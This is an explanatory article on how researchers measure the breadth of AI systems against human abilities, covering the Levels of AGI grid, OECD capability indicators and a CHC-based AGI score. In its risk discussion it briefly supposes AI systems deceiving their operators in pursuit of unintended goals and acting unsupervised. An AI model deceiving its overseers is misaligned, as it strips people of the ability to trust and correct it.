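# Measuring the Cognitive Breadth of AI Systems Against Human Abilities

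## What does it mean to call an AI system broad or narrow?

The breadth of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which many writers call its generality, is the range of abilities or kinds of task in which it reaches a stated standard. A narrow system reaches the standard in one or a few kinds of task, and a broad one reaches it in many. Researchers mostly measure breadth against human abilities. Their reference point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly able as a person, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. The definition of breadth matters in practice because a number of writers have argued that AI cannot threaten humanity while it stays narrow, and that argument depends on what counts as narrow.

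### Breadth, performance and autonomy

Breadth is different from performance, which is how well a system does at one ability or task, usually relative to people. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, played chess better than any human but had almost no breadth. The computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) points out in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that it could not even move the pieces on a physical board.

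Chatbots have a broader range of abilities than Deep Blue. ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, could translate, give advice and write code, but it did none of these nearly as well as Deep Blue played chess, and people had to check its facts. For this reason, the journalist George Musser treats level of ability and generality as independent dimensions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

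Autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person directing or checking each step, is another distinct property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated several systems for autonomy and generality on scales from 0 to 5. Waymo's self-driving car got 4 for autonomy, because it deals with traffic on its own, and 2 for generality, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, because it could handle many subjects but a person had to start every task and check the result. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, got 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. These ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, not test results, but it is hard to dispute that ChatGPT-3.5, the broadest of the three systems, was also the least autonomous.

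A system's autonomy can also change while its abilities stay the same. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) argues that autonomy depends on how someone configures a system, not on which tools it has. A programmer can set a coding agent such as Claude Code to carry out many steps from a single prompt. If the programmer made it stop for approval after each step, it would have the same abilities but less autonomy. So a high breadth score doesn't show how independently a system will act, or what its propensities are, meaning what it tends to do as distinct from what it is able to do.

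Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at the lowest level of generality above zero because it plays only Go. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count it as a step up in generality from Deep Blue because the algorithms behind it could also learn chess and Atari video games. The first judgment is about the finished program, which is narrow, and the second is about the method that produced it, which is much less so. Most measures test what a finished system can do, but a few test what it can learn.

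### Three choices behind every measure

"Human-level" is not a definite threshold. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks "which humans, and at which capabilities". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Anyone who builds a measure has to settle at least these three things.

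Definitions of breadth differ partly in what they count. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, counts tasks when he describes AGI as able to do nearly any cognitive task that people can do. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work, which points to occupations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) counts abilities and lists ten, including memory, attention and reasoning. The choice of unit also determines whether physical skill matters. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), one influential scheme from Google DeepMind treats physical skill as adding to generality but not required for it.

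The judgement also depends on the reference group, the people with whom the system is compared. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Aguirre's "full" AGI has to match top human experts, a far harder comparison. The group matters even for judgements that sound absolute. Magnus Carlsen is a great chess player relative to people, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, observe that it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does.

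The last choice is the standard, which consists of the pass mark on each unit and the number of units a system must pass to be called general. Pass marks are often percentiles. A system at the 60th percentile outperforms 60% of the people in the reference group.

An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a system takes eight tests, and the testers compare its results with those of people who do each task for a living and those of adults in general. They will call the system general if it passes on more than half of the units.

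| Ability | Task | Percentile among professionals | Percentile among all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Summarising a report | 60 | 90 |
| Arithmetic | Checking a set of accounts | 70 | 95 |
| Knowledge | Answering medical questions | 55 | 97 |
| Spatial | Reading a floor plan | 40 | 70 |
| Spatial | Planning a delivery route | 35 | 65 |
| Spatial | Planning how to load a van | 30 | 55 |
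| Spatial | Judging distances in a photograph | 15 | 30 |
| Spatial | Working out assembly steps from a drawing | 10 | 20 |

Start with tasks as the unit, professionals as the reference group and the 50th percentile as the pass mark. The system passes three tasks out of eight, so it is narrow. Now change one thing at a time:

- With all adults as the reference group, it passes six tasks out of eight and is general.
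- With professionals again but a pass mark at the 25th percentile, it also passes six out of eight and is general.
- With the original group and pass mark but abilities as the unit, it passes three abilities out of four (language, arithmetic and knowledge, but not spatial ability) and is general.

The system itself has not changed. The third switch makes a difference because the list happened to include five spatial tasks, and counting by ability reduces those five failures to one. Counting by occupation could have the opposite effect, because if every occupation on the testers' list required one of the spatial tasks, the system would be fit for none of them.

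### Percentiles and jagged profiles

A percentile shows where a system ranks against a sample of people, but not how far ahead or behind it is. A system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same percentile as one that beats them by a wide margin. Burnell and colleagues also caution that no practical sample captures everything people can do, so even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would need more scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

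The invented system answers medical questions better than 97% of adults but works out assembly steps better than only 20%. Researchers call such a pattern a jagged profile, meaning that a system is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. People have strengths and weaknesses too, but theirs are familiar, and an observer can usually guess what else a person can do from what that person does well. Such guesses often fail with machines. Bundy warned in 2017 that people who see a program win at Go assume it must be clever in other ways.

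Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect the unevenness to appear within single domains too, with superhuman insight next to mistakes few people would make. They think this rules out a single scale of intelligence. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and compute that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could choose other, equally plausible weights and get a very different number.

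Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that any weighting of abilities is a choice, but some comparisons are still possible. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the narrator composes better music than his sister and she writes better novels, so there is no obvious way to say who is smarter. If she were better at two thousand things and he at one, it would be silly to call them equally smart. The choice of weights matters most when a system is better than people at many things and worse at many others.

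### The argument from narrowness to safety

The usual argument that breadth bears on danger starts from how people came to control their surroundings. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale goes miles below the sea. People have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed, though nothing in their ancestry prepared them for the sky or the deep ocean. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this to the versatility of human minds. Richard Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles* adds that intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. If wide-ranging ability gave people control, then a system without that range seems to have no way of taking control from them.

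Goldfeder and colleagues would object to the starting point, because they deny that human intelligence is general. They say people are specialists in the tasks that evolution set them, and can't see their own blind spots. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. This dispute matters little to the argument about safety, though. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that human intelligence is not universal. Their argument depends on people being much broader than falcons and chess programs, which nobody in this dispute denies.

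A more awkward objection, recorded in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), is that people became dominant through a combination of tools, dexterous hands, upright walking, vocal cords and a large brain. If so, a test of cognitive breadth covers only part of what made people powerful. This might reassure someone worried about a system with no body, but it also makes breadth a less complete guide to power.

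Bundy gives the fullest argument that AI systems do not threaten humanity because they are narrow. He reviewed celebrated systems from the previous two decades and found that each had a single skill. Deep Blue could only play chess, AlphaGo could only play Go, the self-driving car that won a 2007 contest could only drive, and IBM's Watson could only play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He expected the future to bring a "zoo" of such machines, each suited to its job, and thought they would endanger only individuals who trusted them outside their competence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about GPT-3, an early large language model that is much broader. It grants that GPT-3 can do a wide variety of tasks, but says that its generality, performance and understanding of the world are still too low for it to be a significant risk to humanity's existence.

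The argument also appears in popular writing. Marr (2024), in *Why AI Won’t Take Over The World Anytime Soon*, begins his case with narrow AI, and Age of Transformation's *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information* claims that rapid progress is confined to an extremely narrow domain. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives a conditional version of the argument, in which the risk is not yet pressing but protective measures become necessary as systems move toward general intelligence.

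All of these lean, more or less openly, on two premises:

1. A system has to have something like human breadth before it can threaten humanity.
2. Current systems lack that breadth.

If both are true, the conclusion follows. Neither is obvious.

Bundy gives a counterexample to the first. He allows that a "dumb" machine could endanger humanity if given the autonomy to launch weapons of mass destruction, and he thinks the United States came close to this with the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983. Satellites were to detect Soviet missiles and lasers to destroy them within seconds, too fast for any human to intervene. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had already reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese. Such a machine has hardly any breadth, and all of its danger comes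 from its autonomy and what people have connected it to.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and suggests ways that existing kinds of AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival without any AGI. A person could also use a narrow system as a weapon. That person already has human breadth, so the system only has to supply the one ability the person lacks. Aguirre, by contrast, thinks the danger is gravest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can govern the risks from more limited systems. So the first premise looks stronger for a system that displaces people by itself than for one that contributes to a catastrophe.

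Bundy's evidence for the second premise is out of date. His examples each did one thing, but the chatbots that arrived a few years later can do many. This doesn't show that they are as broad as people, and when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, other researchers disagreed. Whether current systems lack human breadth depends on the unit, the reference group and the standard, as it did for the invented system with its eight tests.

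An argument that a system is too narrow to be dangerous has to use the same definition of breadth when it claims that danger requires breadth and when it claims that the system lacks it. Aguirre's full AGI performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It is easy to argue that a system falls short of that. But Aguirre notes that no human has this type of intelligence, and individual people have been dangerous without it, so the claim that danger requires it is hard to believe. A lower bar, such as the median adult's level on most abilities, makes that claim easier to accept, but makes it harder to defend the claim that the system falls short.

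## How do scales of levels classify a system's generality?

Some researchers have replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale of levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known scale, "Levels of AGI", in *Position*. They circulated a first version in 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses:

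1. A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. This sets aside the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a machine that literally has a mind, because scientists don't agree on how to test for one.
2. It should cover both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong doesn't perform well enough.
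3. It should require cognitive tasks, and also metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should not require physical tasks, which excludes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. A system qualifies once it has demonstrated the ability, even if nobody has put it to work. Laws or public opinion could keep a very able system out of the economy.
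5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if this makes the scoring harder to automate.
6. The definition should mark stages along the way, as the levels of driving automation do for cars.

### The grid

The resulting grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems, which have a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who already have the relevant skill, so the reference group changes with the task. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

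| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
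| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

These placements date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate. The 2025 revision renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but did not update the placements, so they show how the scale works rather than where current systems stand.

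A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and questions of fact, so they were classified as Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish each model's mix of levels so that users know where it is weak.

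The rating of DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, shows how easily raters can switch reference groups. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their own rule calls for a comparison with adults who can draw, and beating 90% of them is much harder than beating most people. They add that the program may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. Their principle that demonstrated ability is enough supports the Expert rating, but their principle that tests should approximate real use supports the Competent one.

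### How many tasks are "most"?

A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most cognitive tasks". A system at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 30th on the other 40% would be at least Emerging, assuming that the 30th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person.

If "most" means more than half, the 60% of tasks on which the system scores at the 95th percentile are enough. That score lies between the Expert mark of 90 and the Exceptional mark of 99, so the system is an Expert AGI. If "most" means 90%, some of the weak tasks have to count too. The system scores below the 50th percentile on those, so it is only an Emerging AGI.

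Let S(p) be the share of tasks on which a system reaches at least the pth percentile, and let q be the share that counts as "most". For Levels 2 to 4, the system reaches a level if S(p) is at least q at that level's percentile. Suppose S(50) and S(90) are both 60% and S(99) is zero. The system is then Expert if q is 60% or lower and Emerging if q is higher, so no value of q makes it Competent.

The choice of q also changes how systems rank. A system at the 55th percentile on every task is Competent whatever q is. It ranks below the uneven system if "most" means more than half and above it if "most" means 90%.

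Morris and colleagues don't settle how to classify the uneven system. They say that a system can be assumed to have a given level of generality if it passes the majority of a future benchmark at that level. But they also hesitate to name a required percentage, and expect it to be "very high", though probably not 100%. Elsewhere they say that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. The uneven system passes by the first remark and probably fails by the other two.

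Even if q were fixed, the 60% would still depend on which tasks are on the list. Suppose the system is strong on 60 of 100 tasks. If the testers add 30 tasks of the kind it is weak at, it is strong on 60 of 130, or 46%, and no longer passes even if the scale requires only a simple majority.

"Levels of AGI" comes with no such list. Morris and colleagues decline to propose a benchmark, because they think the work is too complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They describe what they would want from one:

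- It should test language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skill, creativity and learning, among other things.
- It should include open-ended tasks that people have to judge.
- Testers should keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do.

The scales leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory and the uneven system was weak at it, the system might not belong in the general column. The scales also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools. For example, a self-driving car looks safer compared with someone driving without modern safety aids than with someone who has them.

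The grid provides percentiles and a vocabulary, but anyone placing a system on it has to choose the tasks and the share of them the system must pass. The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, is meant to supply the missing tests.

### Degrees of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a valuable starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees. This is a fair objection to the grid, but less so to the definition behind it, since Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be of any size. The grid has only two columns, so a self-driving car and a Go program both count as narrow, although driving involves many more kinds of task than Go.

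Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades instead, above a zero for systems that can't perform a task in any domain:

| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | One task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games | Waymo's car |
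| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks that call on different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive tasks | None |
| G.5: Fully general | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

The lower grades separate systems that "Levels of AGI" groups together, but the middle grade, G.3, covers a wide range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic that could control a web browser and other software, gets the same grade as ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it higher for autonomy, its effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. But a system could add many domains and stay at G.3 until it covered more than half of all domains.

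The grades also have no percentiles. A system has to "operate successfully" in a domain, but it isn't clear how well it must perform. Suppose each of the uneven system's tasks is a separate domain. If success means the level of a strong professional, the system succeeds in 60% of domains and is at G.4. If the 30th percentile is good enough, it succeeds in all of them and is fully general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of breadth is finer than that of Morris and colleagues, but its standard of performance is vaguer. G.4 also raises the same problem with majorities, because someone has to list the domains before counting them.

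### Nine scales of ability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI separately on nine human abilities in its AI Capability Indicators and gives no overall grade for breadth. It released the indicators in a beta version on 3 June 2025. It had also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why it measures AI by abilities rather than work tasks. A modern economy has thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for a readable summary, and a single task usually needs several abilities that AI may have to different degrees. The list of abilities includes handling objects and controlling robots, physical skills that "Levels of AGI" does not require.

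Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. On the OECD's language scale, a Level 1 system matches keywords, as a simple web search does. At Level 2 it produces grammatical sentences, and at Level 3 it reliably gets the meaning right and shows some reasoning. At Level 4 it interprets context properly and works in many languages, including some with little written material. A Level 5 system handles tone and humour, thinks critically and learns continuously.

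A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts rated AI at the highest level at which it performed reliably, using benchmarks, competitions and analyses of particular systems, and their own judgement where these were lacking. The quality of the evidence therefore varies a lot. The OECD counts thousands of language tests, but relatively few that address the full complexity of social interaction, and no comprehensive benchmark of creativity.

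The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings as of November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Sound analytical reasoning, freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's robot dog AIBO | A body and an identity (GPT-4o), good problem solving (AIBO) |
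| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs | Reliable work on problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Intentions, judgement of its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Evaluation of their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Step-by-step learning from the world |
| Vision | 3 | Advanced vision systems | Tolerance of large changes in lighting and objects |
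| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Work in cluttered, changing places |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Multi-step tasks, reliable work with people |

The word "most" is a problem here too, because an AI system earns a level by consistently and reliably showing most aspects of that level's description. Language models only just reached Level 3 for language. They invented facts, reasoned poorly and couldn't learn as they went along, but they met most of the other requirements.

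The OECD put the steps that AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. It acknowledges that this is why every rating came out at 2 or 3. The gap between Levels 3 and 4 could be much larger than the gap between 2 and 3, so a 3 doesn't mean that a system has three-fifths of human ability.

A more serious problem for measuring breadth is that no single system earned all these ratings. AlphaZero, a program for board games, set the level for creativity, while language models were typically at Level 2. Rule-based planners set the level for problem solving. The OECD put language models closer to Level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle, although they could read problems written in everyday language, a Level 3 skill. The table therefore describes AI as a field, which can be broad even if every system in it is narrow.

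The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. As the ratings work now, nine specialized systems could meet that benchmark between them, each reaching Level 5 on a different scale. Testing the breadth of a single system would require rating that system on all nine scales.

The OECD criticises Morris and colleagues for describing human abilities in abstract terms that are hard to measure, such as "outperforms 100% of humans". The OECD's own top levels are open to the same complaint. Experts estimated where some of the higher levels lie without solid measurements. Level 5 for social interaction requires unlimited social memory and a place in any social environment, neither of which any person has. The OECD admits that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans to make this clearer.

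The ratings are also old. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition in June 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote in February, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, that AI still lagged behind people in continual learning, metacognition, creativity and physical tasks, among other areas. They cite the 2025 indicators for that list, so it isn't a new assessment.

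*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, uses the scales differently, comparing the level AI has reached on each scale with the level an occupation requires. AI comes closest to the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from those of jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. This gives a rough idea of how many kinds of work AI could affect. But if the levels come from different systems, a small gap doesn't mean any one system could do the job.

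### Scales of autonomy and use

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. For each level of autonomy, they give examples of risks and predict which systems are likely to make it practical.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely to become practical with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | No AI needed | Those that exist already |
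| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | People treating AI as human, rapid social change |
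| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment (AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend), concentration of power |

A narrow system usually needs a higher performance level than a general one to fill the same role. Morris and colleagues reason that general systems perform unevenly across tasks, so an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at the task someone gives it.

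The predictions are about when a system could fill a role well, but people may give it that role earlier. This matters most for the Agent level. Morris and colleagues assume that an Agent acts as people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should. But an operator could leave a much weaker system unsupervised, which would make misalignment a risk long before Exceptional AGI.

Morris and colleagues also link risks to the levels of the grid, based on reasoning rather than experiments. They expect the risks from all narrow systems, and from AGI below the Expert level, to come mostly from human malice or accident. At Expert AGI, they expect job losses and economic disruption, but fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks. They think extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence.

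If they are right, the meaning of "most" also affects the assessment of risk. If "most" means 90%, the uneven system is grouped with systems whose main danger is human misuse. If it means more than half, the system is grouped with those that threaten jobs. Neither definition depends on which tasks make up the system's strong 60%. Morris and colleagues warn that a system that became good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A system that was good at ethical reasoning but not yet at chemical engineering would get the same level if it were strong on the same share of tasks.

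OpenAI's five stages resemble the autonomy scale more than the grid. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown employees a scale of progress towards AGI. In order, the stages are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, "agents" that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and "organizations" that can do the work of an entire organisation.

These stages rank systems by how people could use them, and a system can move up the stages without becoming broader. A program that only designed new drugs could count as an innovator with hardly any breadth, while a chatbot that could discuss every subject would stay at the first stage. The organisation stage probably requires breadth, because running a company or a laboratory involves many different kinds of task. But a firm that does one simple thing needs far less breadth than a hospital, and it is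 unclear from the stage's name which of them the system would have to replace.

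## How does a score based on human ability theory work?

Psychologists who write intelligence tests have to choose which tasks to include, as does anyone who applies "Levels of AGI". Many of these psychologists rely on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues used that hierarchy in *A Definition of AGI* to build a test that gives AI systems a single score from 0 to 100%. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory.

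### Where the list of abilities comes from

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have found this repeatedly since the early twentieth century. The correlation is loose, since plenty of people with large vocabularies are bad at number puzzles, and it is stronger between some tests than others. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a smaller number of underlying abilities that would explain these correlations.

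Suppose a thousand adults take four tests, and their scores have the correlations below. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together.

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Shape puzzles | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| General knowledge | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
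| Shape puzzles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Number series | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, but vocabulary and general knowledge correlate more strongly with each other than with the puzzles. A simple explanation is that vocabulary and general knowledge depend on one broad ability, acquired knowledge, while shape puzzles and number series depend on another, reasoning. Let λ be the correlation between a test and the ability it depends on (the same for all four tests), and let φ be the correlation between the two abilities.

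- Two tests of the same ability correlate at λ × λ. This has to equal 0.7, so λ is about 0.84.
- Two tests of different abilities correlate at λ × φ × λ, or 0.7φ. This has to equal 0.4, so φ is about 0.57.

Knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities in this sample, but people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the other. A general ability that contributes to both would explain why.

In the 1940s Raymond Cattell distinguished the ability to reason about new problems from accumulated knowledge, and his student John Horn later added abilities such as visual and auditory processing. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and found three layers of ability. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list of digits. These group into broad abilities, such as working memory, and a general ability sits at the top. Psychologists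 still argue about the top layer, and Horn never accepted that a general ability exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't need the top layer of the CHC hierarchy. In people, scores on puzzles that require reasoning about something new predict results on other mental tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not be true of AI systems, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other broad ability. That seems right, because psychologists derived the hierarchy from differences between people, and AI systems may not differ from one another in the same way. But CHC theory then supplies only a list of abilities to test. It gives no reason to expect that a system good at one ability will be good at the rest, or that a test written for people measures the same ability in a machine.

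### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means performance. The definition does not include economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They also distinguish AGI from several dangerous kinds of AI that might arrive earlier, such as one that could engineer a pandemic.

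The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into parts that mostly correspond to narrow abilities in CHC theory. The table shows how many percentage points each part is worth and how OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored.

| Broad ability | Parts and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
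| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, working out what others think 2, planning 1, adapting to changed rules 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations 2 | 2 | 4 |
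| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, gist of stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, making images and video 3, visual reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten timed tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
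| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

These totals come from the third version of the paper, dated December 2025. The first version gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Some later work uses that figure, including *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a different way to combine the ten scores.

### How the grading works

Most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe each task, give a few examples, and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. They also name benchmarks for many tasks, but often only as a minimum. For example, a system must score at least 90% on two benchmarks to get the point for planning, but doing so doesn't guarantee the point. For other tasks, such as arithmetic, a benchmark is enough. A system earns both arithmetic points if it gets more than 95% on a set of school-level word problems without having memorised the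 answers.

This arrangement exists because companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests. A model can then pass a particular dataset without having the skill the dataset is supposed to measure. An evaluator working from a description of the task can reword the questions or write new ones.

The drawback is that the score depends on the evaluator's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect different people to publish their own estimates, leaving readers to decide whether the grading looks reasonable. So a one-point change, such as the one from 58% to 57%, probably doesn't mean much.

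The standard also varies from task to task, although the definition names a single reference group:

- For naming many uses of a pencil in a minute, a system has to do as well as a typical well-educated adult.
- For physics, chemistry or biology, it needs the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, which American students take at the end of a college-level course in high school. That grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better of those who sit the exam. Passing in two of the three subjects earns full marks for science.
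- For induction, evaluators use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns. A system gets nothing below the 50th percentile of people, half marks from the 50th to the 90th, and full marks from the 90th upwards.

Full marks in mathematics also require competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus, which plenty of university graduates have never studied. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. So a real well-educated adult could easily score less than 100%. GPT-5's 57% means that it met enough of the list's standards to collect 57 points, not that it had 57% of a well-educated adult's ability.

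### Where the points came from

GPT-5 scored very unevenly, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage. GPT-4 had trouble with individual letters inside words and couldn't take in enough text at once to read or proofread long documents. GPT-5 had largely overcome both problems.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of these, reading and writing for 4, and general knowledge for 1. The other 12 come from images and sound: 6 for auditory processing, 4 for visual processing and 2 for working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a system that could neither see nor hear, so it could not earn any of these 12 points. At least 30 of the 100 points depend on images or sound, so a company can raise a text model's score substantially by adding the ability to process them, even if the model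 reasons no better.

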